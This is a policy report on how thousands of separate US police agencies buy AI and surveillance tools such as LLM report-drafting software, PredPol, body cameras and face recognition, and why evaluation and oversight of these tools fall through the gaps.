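# How thousands of small public agencies adopt AI tools, and what oversight misses: the record of American policing

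## Thousands of separate police agencies and how they buy technology

Local governments provide most policing in the United States, and each police agency chooses and buys its own equipment. Besides cars, radios and guns, that equipment now includes artificial intelligence, such as software that uses body-camera audio to write the first draft of a police report, which the officer then edits and signs. No federal body licenses such software before a department uses it. The agency, or the town or county above it, decides whether to adopt it.

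The United States is usually said to have about 18,000 police agencies. *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022), the latest published count, lists 17,541: 11,824 local police departments, 3,051 sheriffs' offices, and a remainder of state police, tribal police, constables, and forces that guard a single campus or transit system. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces. About 69% of the American agencies had fewer than 25 officers, and 795 had only one. The often-quoted "three quarters" is closer to the share for local police departments alone, which is 73%.

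The 1,268 agencies with 100 or more officers, though, employed 64% of all full-time officers. If all of them bought a tool and no other agency did, only 7% of agencies would have it, but nearly two-thirds of full-time officers would work for an agency that had it. Anyone describing how far a tool has spread therefore needs to specify whether they are counting agencies or officers.

Most police chiefs report to a mayor or to a body such as a police commission, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, a brief by Ezeh, Widgery and Canada for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Sheriffs generally answer to the county's voters, though county officials have some say over sheriffs' budgets. In some places the police department chooses its software alone, and in others the city's chief information officer has more influence.

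Friedman, Heydari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policing Police Tech* that makers of police technology, unlike makers of medical devices and even cosmetics, do not work under a comprehensive set of federal rules. That leaves local agencies to judge the technology themselves, but Friedman, Harmon and Heydari (2023) argue in *The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing* that most agencies, including willing ones, lack the capacity to assess and adopt best practices without help. Ponomarenko (2024) observes in *The Small Agency Problem in American Policing* that legal scholars have largely overlooked the thousands of small departments, whose number and obscurity make it hard even to gauge their problems.

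Crump, in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, notes that communities differ greatly in their crime rates, their politics and how far they can trust their police, and concludes that local governments have a valuable role in fitting surveillance policy to local conditions. This is a good argument for letting towns decide whether they want a tool, but a much weaker one for relying on them to judge whether it works, since a town of 10,000 people is poorly equipped to find out.

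### Developer, vendor, deployer

The report-drafting software uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to an input. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A vendor, such as Taser maker Axon, takes a model, adds instructions and a screen for officers to work in, perhaps connects it to the body-camera files, and sells the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, here a police agency. The developer may never deal with the deployer.

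A department that wants to know how the model was trained therefore has to ask the vendor, and the vendor may not know. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form that the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in. It has 23 open questions on topics such as training data and performance. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results. One vendor answered by claiming a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which measures only speed. Some vendors withheld information because competitors can obtain government paperwork through public records requests. But vendors who build on models such as GPT-4 also said they could not disclose information they did not have. Several suggested adding standard options for the common models to the form, because "everyone is using GPT". The researchers interviewed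 only nine people on the vendor side, who sold to local government in general, so the study is better evidence of why the information is missing than of how often it is missing in policing.

Older police AI did one narrow job, such as matching two faces. To build it, developers had to define the task, collect examples with known right answers and measure the errors. With a general-purpose model, a vendor can skip these steps and write a prompt, which is another reason an LLM tool can reach an agency with so little testing. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that safety testing therefore becomes optional instead of being part of building the tool. They also warn that a vendor's tailored packaging can make a general model look like a purpose-built product, even though it still has the general model's weaknesses.

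Their stronger claim, that nobody can quantify accuracy for open-ended text, seems overstated for police reports. A supervisor can at least play the recording and check whether the report correctly describes what the suspect did. Omissions and slanted framing are harder to score. Still, the main obstacle is that checking takes time and the purchase goes through without it.

### The ways to buy

The formal way for a city to buy technology is a competitive tender. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities about the process. The city publishes a request for proposals describing what it needs, and vendors reply in detail. A committee scores the replies; in one city, ten employees marked each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then invited the top three to give a demonstration.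 Lawyers and procurement staff settle a contract, which in some cities the council has to approve. Cities generally had to sign before they could access a system behind the vendor's paywall, and one city that was struggling to reach its vendor learned that the contract entitled it to five phone calls of support. But a tender does at least let several people with different jobs examine the same product and ask for changes.

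Governments also acquire much of their AI by other routes. A government can join another government's existing contract with a vendor, a practice known as piggybacking, and it usually accepts the terms as they stand. Staff can also buy without any competition below a price that each city sets, often with a government purchasing card. These thresholds exist to save effort on small purchases, on the theory that a cheap purchase is a low-risk one. That theory works well for office chairs but badly for AI subscriptions, which can cost very little and still have access to every case file. An IT director in one city told the researchers that the city's central offices could barely see, let alone control, what departments were buying below the threshold.

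Other tools cost the department nothing at first. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against police surveillance, has collected examples:

- **Free trials.** In many jurisdictions a trial does not trigger the reviews that a purchase would. In Fall River, Massachusetts, the police decided not to fund a gunshot-detection system that cost $90,000 a year, then went on using it when the company provided it free.
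- **Gifts.** Police foundations, which are private charities that raise money for a department, buy equipment on its behalf, and so do rich individuals. One billionaire gave $9.4 million for the San Francisco police's real-time investigation centre.
- **Grants.** Sumner, Washington, used a $50,000 grant to cover the whole first year of a licence-plate camera system. After that the city owed about $39,000 a year.

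EFF chose its examples to support its argument, so they show that these routes exist but give little evidence of how common they are. Crump, who is more sympathetic to local decision-making, makes the related point that federal grants can leave it unclear who is responsible for a policy choice.

The last route is to add to something the agency already has. Baltimore's police held public hearings on street cameras in the 2000s, and later put cameras on aircraft without telling the public. They said the flights merely extended the existing camera programme. Vendors can do the same by bundling a new tool into a larger contract, as Axon has done with its AI products.

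Some AI use involves no purchase. Individual officers already put case details into free public chatbots, and when they do so without their department's approval, no procurement rule will catch it.

### One purchase by a 20-officer department

A hypothetical department of 20 officers serves a town of about 10,000 people. The town has a manager, a part-time attorney and a contractor who looks after the computers. The chief sees a report-drafting tool at a conference, and the vendor offers two free months.

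During the trial, the chief and a sergeant ask whether officers like the tool and whether it seems to save time. The computer contractor checks that it runs on the department's machines and that the log-in is secure. The council doesn't hear about the trial because the department hasn't paid for anything.

The vendor then quotes $12,000 a year. The town requires competitive bids only above $25,000, so no committee will score the product against rivals. The manager confirms that the budget can cover it. If someone asks, the attorney reviews the vendor's standard terms, mainly to check who owns the data and who pays if somebody sues. Had the price been higher, the chief could have joined a nearby city's contract, and the attorney would have reviewed terms that city had negotiated. The council sees a software line in next year's budget and asks what it costs.

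The chief writes a short policy requiring officers to review every draft, and the department starts using the tool. The county prosecutor, who will rely on these reports to charge people, may not learn about the tool until one of the reports appears in a case file.

Everyone involved did their job for the town, but nobody measured how often the drafts are wrong because that was never part of anyone's job. A bigger city might do better. Three of the seven that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up a separate AI review, and one ran it through the purchasing system that all its departments had to use. In another, departments such as the police did not have to consult IT staff before buying. Although the sample leaned towards large cities, five of the seven had no capacity to develop AI themselves. A town with a part-time attorney presumably has fewer resources, but no study cited here followed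 such a town.

### Five jobs of oversight

If the town cannot check whether the drafts are reliable, they go unchecked unless someone else does it. Checking them involves five jobs.

1. **Knowing who uses what.** Someone has to keep a list of agencies and their tools. Local ordinances that force disclosure of surveillance technology are the nearest thing to one, and Friedman, Heydari and colleagues counted only 22 municipalities with the American Civil Liberties Union's model version by 2022. Police in several of them had failed to comply.
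2. **Testing before use.** This means an independent evaluation, by people who neither sell the tool nor depend on its sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo on report-drafting tools, explains why it rarely happens. Even the New York police have little incentive to bear the full cost of testing a product and then inform 18,000 other agencies, most of them small and with different needs.
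3. **Keeping records that allow checking.** An audit trail shows later what the AI wrote, what a person changed, and when. The GovAI Coalition offers contract language that gives a government the means to audit a tool's performance, but it only helps a buyer who negotiates a contract.
4. **Collecting incidents.** A department that catches an invented detail in a draft can warn its own officers. Only a shared collection would reveal that forty other departments had caught the same one.
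5. **Having power to restrict or stop use.** A vote may not be enough. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension for licence-plate cameras, and the mayor's office kept them running during a task-force review.

A tool has an oversight gap when nobody does one of these jobs for it. The Federation of American Scientists memo would give the federal Department of Justice much of the first two jobs. The Justice Department would also keep a running record of what has gone well and badly, and research how police departments can audit their own reports. The memo leaves the fifth job, deciding whether to use the tools, to local officials. Friedman, Harmon and Heydari would go further. They argue that Congress can use its power over interstate commerce to regulate police surveillance products, but concede that its power to regulate the agencies directly is less clear.

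### Separate decisions, same product

In fragmented adoption, a technology spreads through the separate decisions of many organizations that don't have to consult or inform one another. People often confuse it with two other things.

Fragmented purchasing is different from an absence of law. Ezeh and colleagues found in early 2025 that no state or locality had a comprehensive set of laws on police use of AI, though there were many narrow ones. At least 18 states had laws on licence-plate readers, and Washington State required testing and an accountability report before a government agency could use face recognition. Police departments in those states still make their own purchases. Conversely, a single national police force could adopt a tool in one decision with no statute governing it.

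Thousands of agencies can decide separately and still all buy the same tool, or buy different tools that run on the same model. If 3,000 departments use one product, one good test could serve all of them at a trivial cost per department. Relins and Birks would object that findings about general-purpose models carry over poorly from one setting to another. Accents, recording quality and the mix of incidents do differ between a rural county and a big city, so the test would have to cover that range. But the task is much the same everywhere, and so is the software. A fault in the model would reach all 3,000 departments at once, and each would see only its own few cases of it.

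## Predictive policing, 2011 to 2023: how it was sold, tested and dropped

Predictive policing means using records of past crime to forecast where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to be involved, and sending police accordingly. PredPol, the best-known American product, came out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. The department began using it in 2011, and dozens of others followed. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023.

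Police agencies bought PredPol in the same scattered way they buy language models, and its history is now documented from first sale to closure. PredPol was far simpler than a language model, however, and did not generate text.

### From crime reports to boxes on a map

PredPol's founders borrowed their model from seismology. Aftershocks tend to follow an earthquake, and some crimes cluster in a similar way: a burglar who has found an easy target may well come back. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided each police area into squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block, and calculated an expected crime rate for each square:

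λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- **λₙ(t)** is the number of crimes per day to expect in square n at time t.
- **μₙ** is the background rate, meaning how much crime the square gets in the long run. The software estimated it from the past 365 days.
- **tᵢ** is the time of an earlier crime in the same square. The sum Σ runs over all such crimes.
- **θ** is the average number of follow-on crimes that each crime sets off.
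- **ω** is the speed at which the extra risk fades.

Each new crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then decays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary there doubles the rate to 0.04. The rate falls to 0.03 after a week and is almost back to 0.02 after a month. A busier square with a background rate of 0.035 and no recent crime ranks below the burgled square for about three days and above it from then on.

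Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software estimated that too. It started with rough values of μ, θ and ω and used them to calculate the probability that each past crime was an aftershock of an earlier one. It then recalculated the three values from those probabilities, and repeated both steps until the values barely changed.

At 4 a.m. each day, the software ranked the squares for each shift and put the top 20 on a map. Commanders printed the map and handed it out at roll call, and officers went to those squares when they had time between calls.

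The algorithm's map changed little from day to day. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, while the division's human analyst repeated 27% from one day to the next. An officer who knew the area would therefore keep seeing the same blocks on the algorithm's map, and would probably have known about many of them already.

The formula also has no term for police activity. If patrols scared off burglars, the software would record only that crime in the square had fallen. If patrols turned up offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, it would record more crime there and send the police back. This second effect is presumably small for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. It matters more for offences such as disorderly conduct, where the count depends heavily on an officer being there to see them.

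### The founders' trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in two police divisions in Kent, England, and three in Los Angeles. During the 58-day Kent test, the algorithm and a crime analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift. Officers saw neither set, so patrols could not affect the result. In Los Angeles, the algorithm and an analyst each produced a map every day, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which they had. The Los Angeles trial covered 510 days between 2011 and 2013, summed across the three divisions.

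The table shows the share of target crimes that fell inside the boxes when officers were not using them. The researchers added the seven-day maps afterwards as a simple method for comparison.

| Division | Algorithm | Crime analyst | Map of the past 7 days' crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
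| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm outperformed the analyst everywhere. In Los Angeles it correctly predicted about twice as much crime as the analyst did, but still missed more than 95% of the crime there. In the Southwest division, it correctly predicted 46 crimes using 4,680 prediction boxes, or roughly one crime for every hundred boxes.

The table omits an obvious comparison with a plain count of the past year's crimes in each square, which an analyst could make in a spreadsheet. The algorithm used 365 days of data and the simple methods it was tested against used seven or fewer, so part of its lead may come from the longer span of data rather than from modeling aftershocks. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which fuller models beat long-term maps, but they did not make that comparison in Kent or Los Angeles.

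The trial's most famous number, a 7.4% reduction in crime, is much less reliable than the accuracy results. The researchers got it by plotting each day's crime against the minutes officers had spent in the boxes, not by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of an estimated 58 with no box patrols.

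This finding has two problems. First, officers patrolled the boxes in their spare time, and they had less of it on days with a lot of crime, so crime and patrol minutes would tend to move in opposite directions even if the patrols deterred nobody. Second, the effect was statistically significant on algorithm days and not on analyst days, but the difference between the two was not significant. Each 1,000 patrol minutes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on algorithm days and 0.47 fewer on analyst days. Based on the published standard errors, the gap of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance.

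Because the days were assigned at random, their crime totals can also be compared directly. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the 62 algorithm days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the daily average was 8.7 on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The published counts for Southwest leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so the same comparison isn't possible there. Normal variation in crime would hide a difference of a few per cent, so these figures don't rule out a small advantage for the algorithm. But a chief would have been wrong to read "7.4%" as the gain from buying the software.

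Mohler and colleagues disclosed that two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol and that three more sat on its board of advisors. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. None of the seven meets this report's definition of an independent evaluator. The trial was careful and randomised, so it still deserves attention, but these ties are a good reason to want a second, independent trial.

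Officials looking for a neutral opinion would have found ratings based on this same trial. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime programmes, rates the model "Promising" on the strength of that one study. Its summary wrongly presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, a university research centre, classes the trial as "Very Rigorous; Effective" in *Micro Places*, part of its database of policing studies.

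### Shreveport and Chicago

Independent researchers did evaluate two other predictive programmes. Neither used PredPol's software, so they bear on the general idea more than on the product.

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used federal money to build their own model. It highlighted squares, 400 feet on a side, where it predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. To test it, six districts were matched in pairs, and one district in each pair was chosen at random to get the predictions. For seven months of 2012, those three districts spent overtime on the highlighted squares, while the other three spent it on places where crimes had already clustered. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the experiment in 2014 and found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with predictions.

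With only six districts, though, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect, and the police did not follow the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, two of the prediction districts, both under one commander, had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. But officers put in about 2,000 hours in each of those two over the trial, against 1,172 in the third, so the extra hours, rather than the map, may explain the difference. RAND estimated that the prediction districts spent 6 to 10% less on the operations, but it had to assume that the two groups would otherwise have worked similar hours.

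Chicago's police made predictions about individuals with their Strategic Subject List, which the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated for them. The list began in 2013 and was at first based on who had been arrested together. A person's risk score rose if someone arrested alongside them later became a homicide victim, or if the victim had been arrested alongside one of those co-arrestees. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the first 426 people on the list for a year. Chicago had 405 homicides in that time, and three of the victims were on the list, which therefore missed more than 99% of them. The people listed were still in real danger, since their homicide rate of 0.7% was more than 200 times the rate for residents with no criminal record.

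Saunders and colleagues compared people on the Chicago police's list with people who had similar records but were not listed, and found no significant difference in their chance of being shot or killed. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that estimate is based on nine arrests. The police suggested that listed people were arrested more often because officers looked at the list for suspects after a shooting. Headquarters had given district commanders almost no guidance on what else to do with it. The researchers watched 48 presentations by commanders at management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

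The study was out of date when it appeared, because RAND had evaluated version 1 and the police announced that they were already on version 5. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The list had meanwhile grown from a few hundred names to scores for 399,412 people. It included everyone arrested on any charge in the previous four years, but excluded people who had been shot and never arrested.

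The inspectors also found that nobody had updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed this for 16%. The county sheriff's office had access to the scores under a signed agreement, and since 2015 officers had been writing them into arrest reports, where prosecutors could read them. Senior staff nevertheless told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores.

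### How a town came to buy it

Small places could afford PredPol. Vice's *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software* drew on contracts that reporters obtained through public records requests. The cheapest contract cost $4,500 a year, and the most expensive, for Tacoma, Washington, cost $120,000 over three years. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000, agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Purchases of this size can be exempt from competitive bidding.

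PredPol also got its customers to help sell its product. Some agencies' contracts obliged them to promote it, according to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013). In WNYC Studios' *Data Cop Out*, journalist Maurice Chammah and presenter Deborah Amos discussed how departments were asked to hold press conferences about its successes. An agency that has promoted a tool has an incentive to keep quiet if it later concludes that the tool does nothing. San Francisco's police had an early chance to try PredPol, but their technology chief doubted that it worked, and as of 2013 they had not signed.

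In 2023, Geolitica's website still carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant. He described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot and said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the prediction boxes. Captain David Guarino, of the same department, told reporters that he did not know of the robbery and that officers had rarely used the software, if at all. "That's why we ended up getting rid of it," he said. The reporters could not reach the sergeant, who had retired in 2018.

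A department thinking of buying would have had trouble finding people like Guarino, or another department that had stopped using the product. In June 2020 the company was advertising "less bias, more transparency, and more accountability", as quoted in The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), but it would not say who its customers were. Boing Boing's *Is this the full list of US cities that have bought* (2018) compiled a list from the addresses of login pages, which the company would "neither confirm nor deny". Its chief executive told Vice that the number of active customers was confidential. He said most clients preferred not to discuss their use of the product and that this was normal in business, which is probably true.

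Police in San Pablo, California, a town of 2.4 square miles and fewer than 40,000 residents, used PredPol from 2013 until July 2015. Captain Brian Bubar, a patrol officer at the time, recalled in *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) that the chief came to a briefing and announced a great new tool that was going to reduce crime. The department had no dedicated IT staff and no plan for training its sergeants, and Bubar could never explain to other officers how the software chose its boxes. The boxes mostly covered places the officers already knew about. Bubar said it became "almost offensive" to officers that the city was spending money on the software.

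Lipton, a reporter at MuckRock, which helps people file public records requests, asked more than 50 agencies that had used PredPol for their records on it. Some sent contracts, training materials or the founders' papers. None sent a validation study, a check of whether the predictions were accurate locally, even though PredPol had been on sale for about eight years. Not every agency replied, and a department could have run an informal check without keeping a document.

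### How agencies dropped it

In Los Angeles, a local campaign group called the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for an audit. The city's civilian police commission ordered one that August, and the police department's inspector general issued it in March 2019. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, he concluded that the department's data were inadequate to measure its programmes' effect on crime. Records of "dosage", the time officers spent in the boxes, were too vague. Mohler and colleagues had logged this time minute by minute for their trial in the same city, but the department evidently did not keep its records to the same standard afterwards.

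The inspector general also examined Operation LASER, which the department had started in 2009 with nearly $1 million in federal grants. Under LASER, the department marked out areas for extra patrols and kept lists of "chronic offenders" to monitor, aiming to remove them from the community. The audit disclosed that the police had suspended LASER in August 2018, which an organiser of the campaign against it said she had not known.

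In October 2019 more than 400 academics signed a letter to the commission disputing claims that research supported PredPol. At about the same time, the police announced that they would start measuring how well their data-driven methods worked. They never reached a conclusion about PredPol, because the police chief ended the programme in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on the budget. Two months later Santa Cruz, California, the company's home city and an early customer, banned predictive policing over concerns about racial bias.

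Agencies gave very different reasons for leaving. Los Angeles cited cost, and Santa Cruz cited civil rights. Officers in San Pablo and in Elgin, Illinois, doubted that they learned anything new from the boxes. The company told Elgin that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime, but only after the city had bought it and complained. Plainfield had barely used the product. Chicago police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would stop scoring people. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reported that the programme ended when its federal grant did. The department had spent $3.8 million of federal money on the programme and did not have a copy of the algorithm.

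These are only the stated reasons. A police chief facing protests may find it easier to blame the budget than to agree with the protesters, and campaigners in Los Angeles had good grounds for thinking they had won. Either way, none of these departments dropped the software because it had measured the effect and found it inadequate, so none had a result to pass on.

No one had the job of passing on what departments had learned. Contracts in South Jordan, Mountain View, Palo Alto, Atlanta, Tacoma and El Monte appear to have ended between 2014 and 2016, yet Plainfield was paying for the same product in 2018. Plainfield could have heard Bubar's complaints in a ten-minute phone call if it had known to call San Pablo. After Los Angeles gave up PredPol, CrimeSolutions noted this on its page but kept the "Promising" rating. That was reasonable under the site's own rules, since a lapsed contract is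 not a study, but it shows how little of what departments learned could reach an official source.

Geolitica did not announce its closure on its website or social media accounts. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and was formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own similar patrol product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime, but it had bought HunchLab, another predictive policing product, in 2018. Geolitica had been moving away from prediction. In 2022 it offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and the city chose the cheapest. Only the most expensive included automatic patrol suggestions.

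### Was it right less than 1% of the time?

The best evidence on how PredPol performed for an ordinary customer came from journalists. In January 2021 they found predictions for dozens of cities on an unprotected server, linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. The Markup (2021) called the resulting investigation the first independent examination of the company's actual predictions across the country.

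The reporters found that the software sent police disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. The journalist Jesse Singal objected in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that they had not tried to find out whether the software worked. His objection was fair, but even software that worked could have placed an unfair burden on those neighbourhoods.

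Accuracy was hard to check because, if officers visited a box and no crime happened, the prediction may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime. To tell which, a researcher needs to know which boxes the police visited. The reporters asked all 38 departments in their study for this data, and only Plainfield supplied enough to use. It showed so few visits that the reporters first assumed the records were incomplete, but officials explained that officers had hardly ever followed the predictions the department was paying for. This made the test possible, because visits could have prevented few of the predicted crimes.

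The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reported the results in 2023. The software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The reporters removed the 129 that coincided with a police visit, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type took place in the box during the predicted shift, which lasted a little over 11 hours. They used 600-foot boxes instead of the official 500-foot ones to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and serious assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

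These numbers sound disastrous, but a low score was partly built in. The software produced about 80 boxes a day. On the worst day of the period Plainfield had 22 reported crimes of any kind, and only 336 reports in the whole ten months were of the types the software was trying to predict, or a little over one a day. If every one of those crimes had fallen in its own box, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. (It could go somewhat higher, because boxes for different shifts overlapped and one crime could match two of them.)

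The chance of a crime also depends on the length of the shift. The Shreveport police highlighted squares with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Spread evenly over the month, a 40% chance comes to less than 1% for any 12-hour shift. Even in the founders' own trial, where the algorithm did well, there was about one crime for every hundred boxes in Southwest Los Angeles.

A fairer measure compares how many of the crimes fell inside the boxes with how many would have by chance. The Markup published the counts needed for this comparison. Of the 336 crimes, 34 (10%) fell inside the boxes, including 20 of 139 robberies and serious assaults (14%) and 8 of 116 burglaries (7%).

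Plainfield covers about six square miles, so one 600-foot box takes up roughly 1/465 of the city. About nine boxes for robbery and assault were active at any moment, covering about 2% of the city, and about 16 for burglary, covering a little over 3%. On this rough calculation, the software did about seven times as well as random boxes for robbery and assault, and about twice as well for burglary. The reporters concluded that it did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems about right for burglary and too harsh for robbery and assault, although with 20 and 8 hits neither ratio is precise.

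Predicting crime better than randomly chosen boxes is easy because crime is so concentrated. A study that the reporters cite found that half of all reported incidents in Seattle over 14 years came from 4.5% of its blocks. A list of Plainfield's highest-crime blocks would also have beaten random boxes, without the city paying $20,500. The software was worth buying only if it predicted crime better than that list, or better than what patrol officers already knew. Nobody has published that comparison for Plainfield, though it would take little more than the city's 2017 crime reports to draw up the list and its 2018 reports to test it.

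Even a better hit rate would not show whether the boxes helped the police. A typical visit to a box in Plainfield lasted about 20 minutes. With a 0.6% chance of a robbery or assault in an 11-hour shift, an officer would have to make roughly 6,000 visits to be present for one. The product's value therefore depended almost entirely on deterrence, which a hit rate cannot measure. Arrests cannot measure it either, because nobody is arrested for a crime that was prevented. The software was meant to prevent crimes, so it could have worked even though none of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction.

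The Plainfield data also have gaps that are common in crime records. Victims report well under half of violent crimes to the police, and when one incident involved several offences, the city recorded only the most serious. Both gaps would make the software look worse than it was. Plainfield was only one of dozens of customers and may not have been typical.

The courts did not produce better information. When police make an arrest on patrol, prosecutors have no reason to mention that software suggested the street, and often would not know. In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called this lack of information a "fundamental hurdle" to a fair defence. The National District Attorneys Association asked some of its members, and none had heard of a prediction coming up in a case.

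## Body cameras, face recognition and licence-plate readers, 2014 to 2026

While PredPol was signing up customers one town at a time, three other technologies were reaching far more police agencies. Federal grants helped pay for body cameras. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, gave free trials to individual officers. Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate readers, sold each town a few cameras along with access to thousands of cameras in other towns.

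### Body cameras and federal grants

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old. No camera recorded the shooting, and witnesses disagreed about what happened. That December President Obama proposed spending $75 million over three years to help police buy 50,000 body cameras. In September 2015 the Justice Department announced its first large round of grants, about $23 million to 73 agencies. Each agency had to match the money from its own budget and show that it had a plan for policy and training before it bought cameras.

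By 2016, 47% of general-purpose police agencies had acquired body cameras, according to Hyland's *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (2018), a Justice Department survey. Among agencies with 500 or more full-time officers, the share was 80%. In all, thousands of agencies had acquired cameras, far more than had received a federal grant, so most must have found the money elsewhere and were free to ignore the conditions attached to the grants.

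The best-known evidence at the time came from Rialto, California. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 988 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. Farrar was Rialto's police chief. Officers used force 8 times on the camera shifts and 17 times on the others, but if cameras made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in nine.

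*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports a much bigger test in Washington, D.C. The researchers worked with the city's police to assign 2,224 officers at random, 1,189 to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not search for a favourable result afterwards. They used police and court records to compare the two groups over at least seven months. The differences in use of force and in complaints from the public were small, and chance could easily explain them.

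Two decent reasons remain to doubt that the cameras did nothing. Officers with and without cameras often answered the same calls, so those without them may also have behaved as if they were being filmed. The D.C. police had already been through years of federal supervision over their use of force, which may have left less to improve, and a department with worse habits might have gained more.

Later reviews have not settled how much body cameras help. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force. Complaints fell, but this could be because encounters went better or because people were less willing to complain once they knew a recording existed. *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) was more optimistic, estimating that the benefits were worth about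 five times the cost. Much of that figure depends on putting a dollar value on a reduction in force that the trials measure only roughly.

Departments bought body cameras largely on the promise that they would reduce the use of force, and about half the country's agencies already had them when the D.C. results first came out in October 2017. The cameras have other uses, such as settling what happened in a disputed shooting, and their recordings now supply the audio for AI-drafted reports.

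Some small departments had given up body cameras by then because of the cost of storing video. The Justice Department had told grant recipients that they would have to cover that cost themselves in the long term. The police in Clarksville, Indiana, a town of about 22,000, had used cameras since 2012 and kept the video for 30 days. In 2016 a new state law required 190 days, which meant storing more than six times as much. The Associated Press reported that September that Clarksville had shelved its cameras because the chief expected to pay $50,000 to $100,000 in the first year. By January 2019 the Washington Post had found other small departments giving up their cameras.

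A grant at least lets the funder set conditions. The Justice Department asked police departments that received body-camera grants for policies and training plans. It could also have routinely required them to choose at random which officers got cameras first. This would have been little burden, since few departments can equip everyone on the same day anyway, and several dozen trials might have produced results before the other half of the country's departments bought cameras.

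### Face recognition and free trials

Clearview AI copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the app returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Hill (2020) brought the company to public attention in a New York Times article, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*. She reported that its most effective sales technique was to give officers a 30-day free trial and let them persuade their departments to pay.

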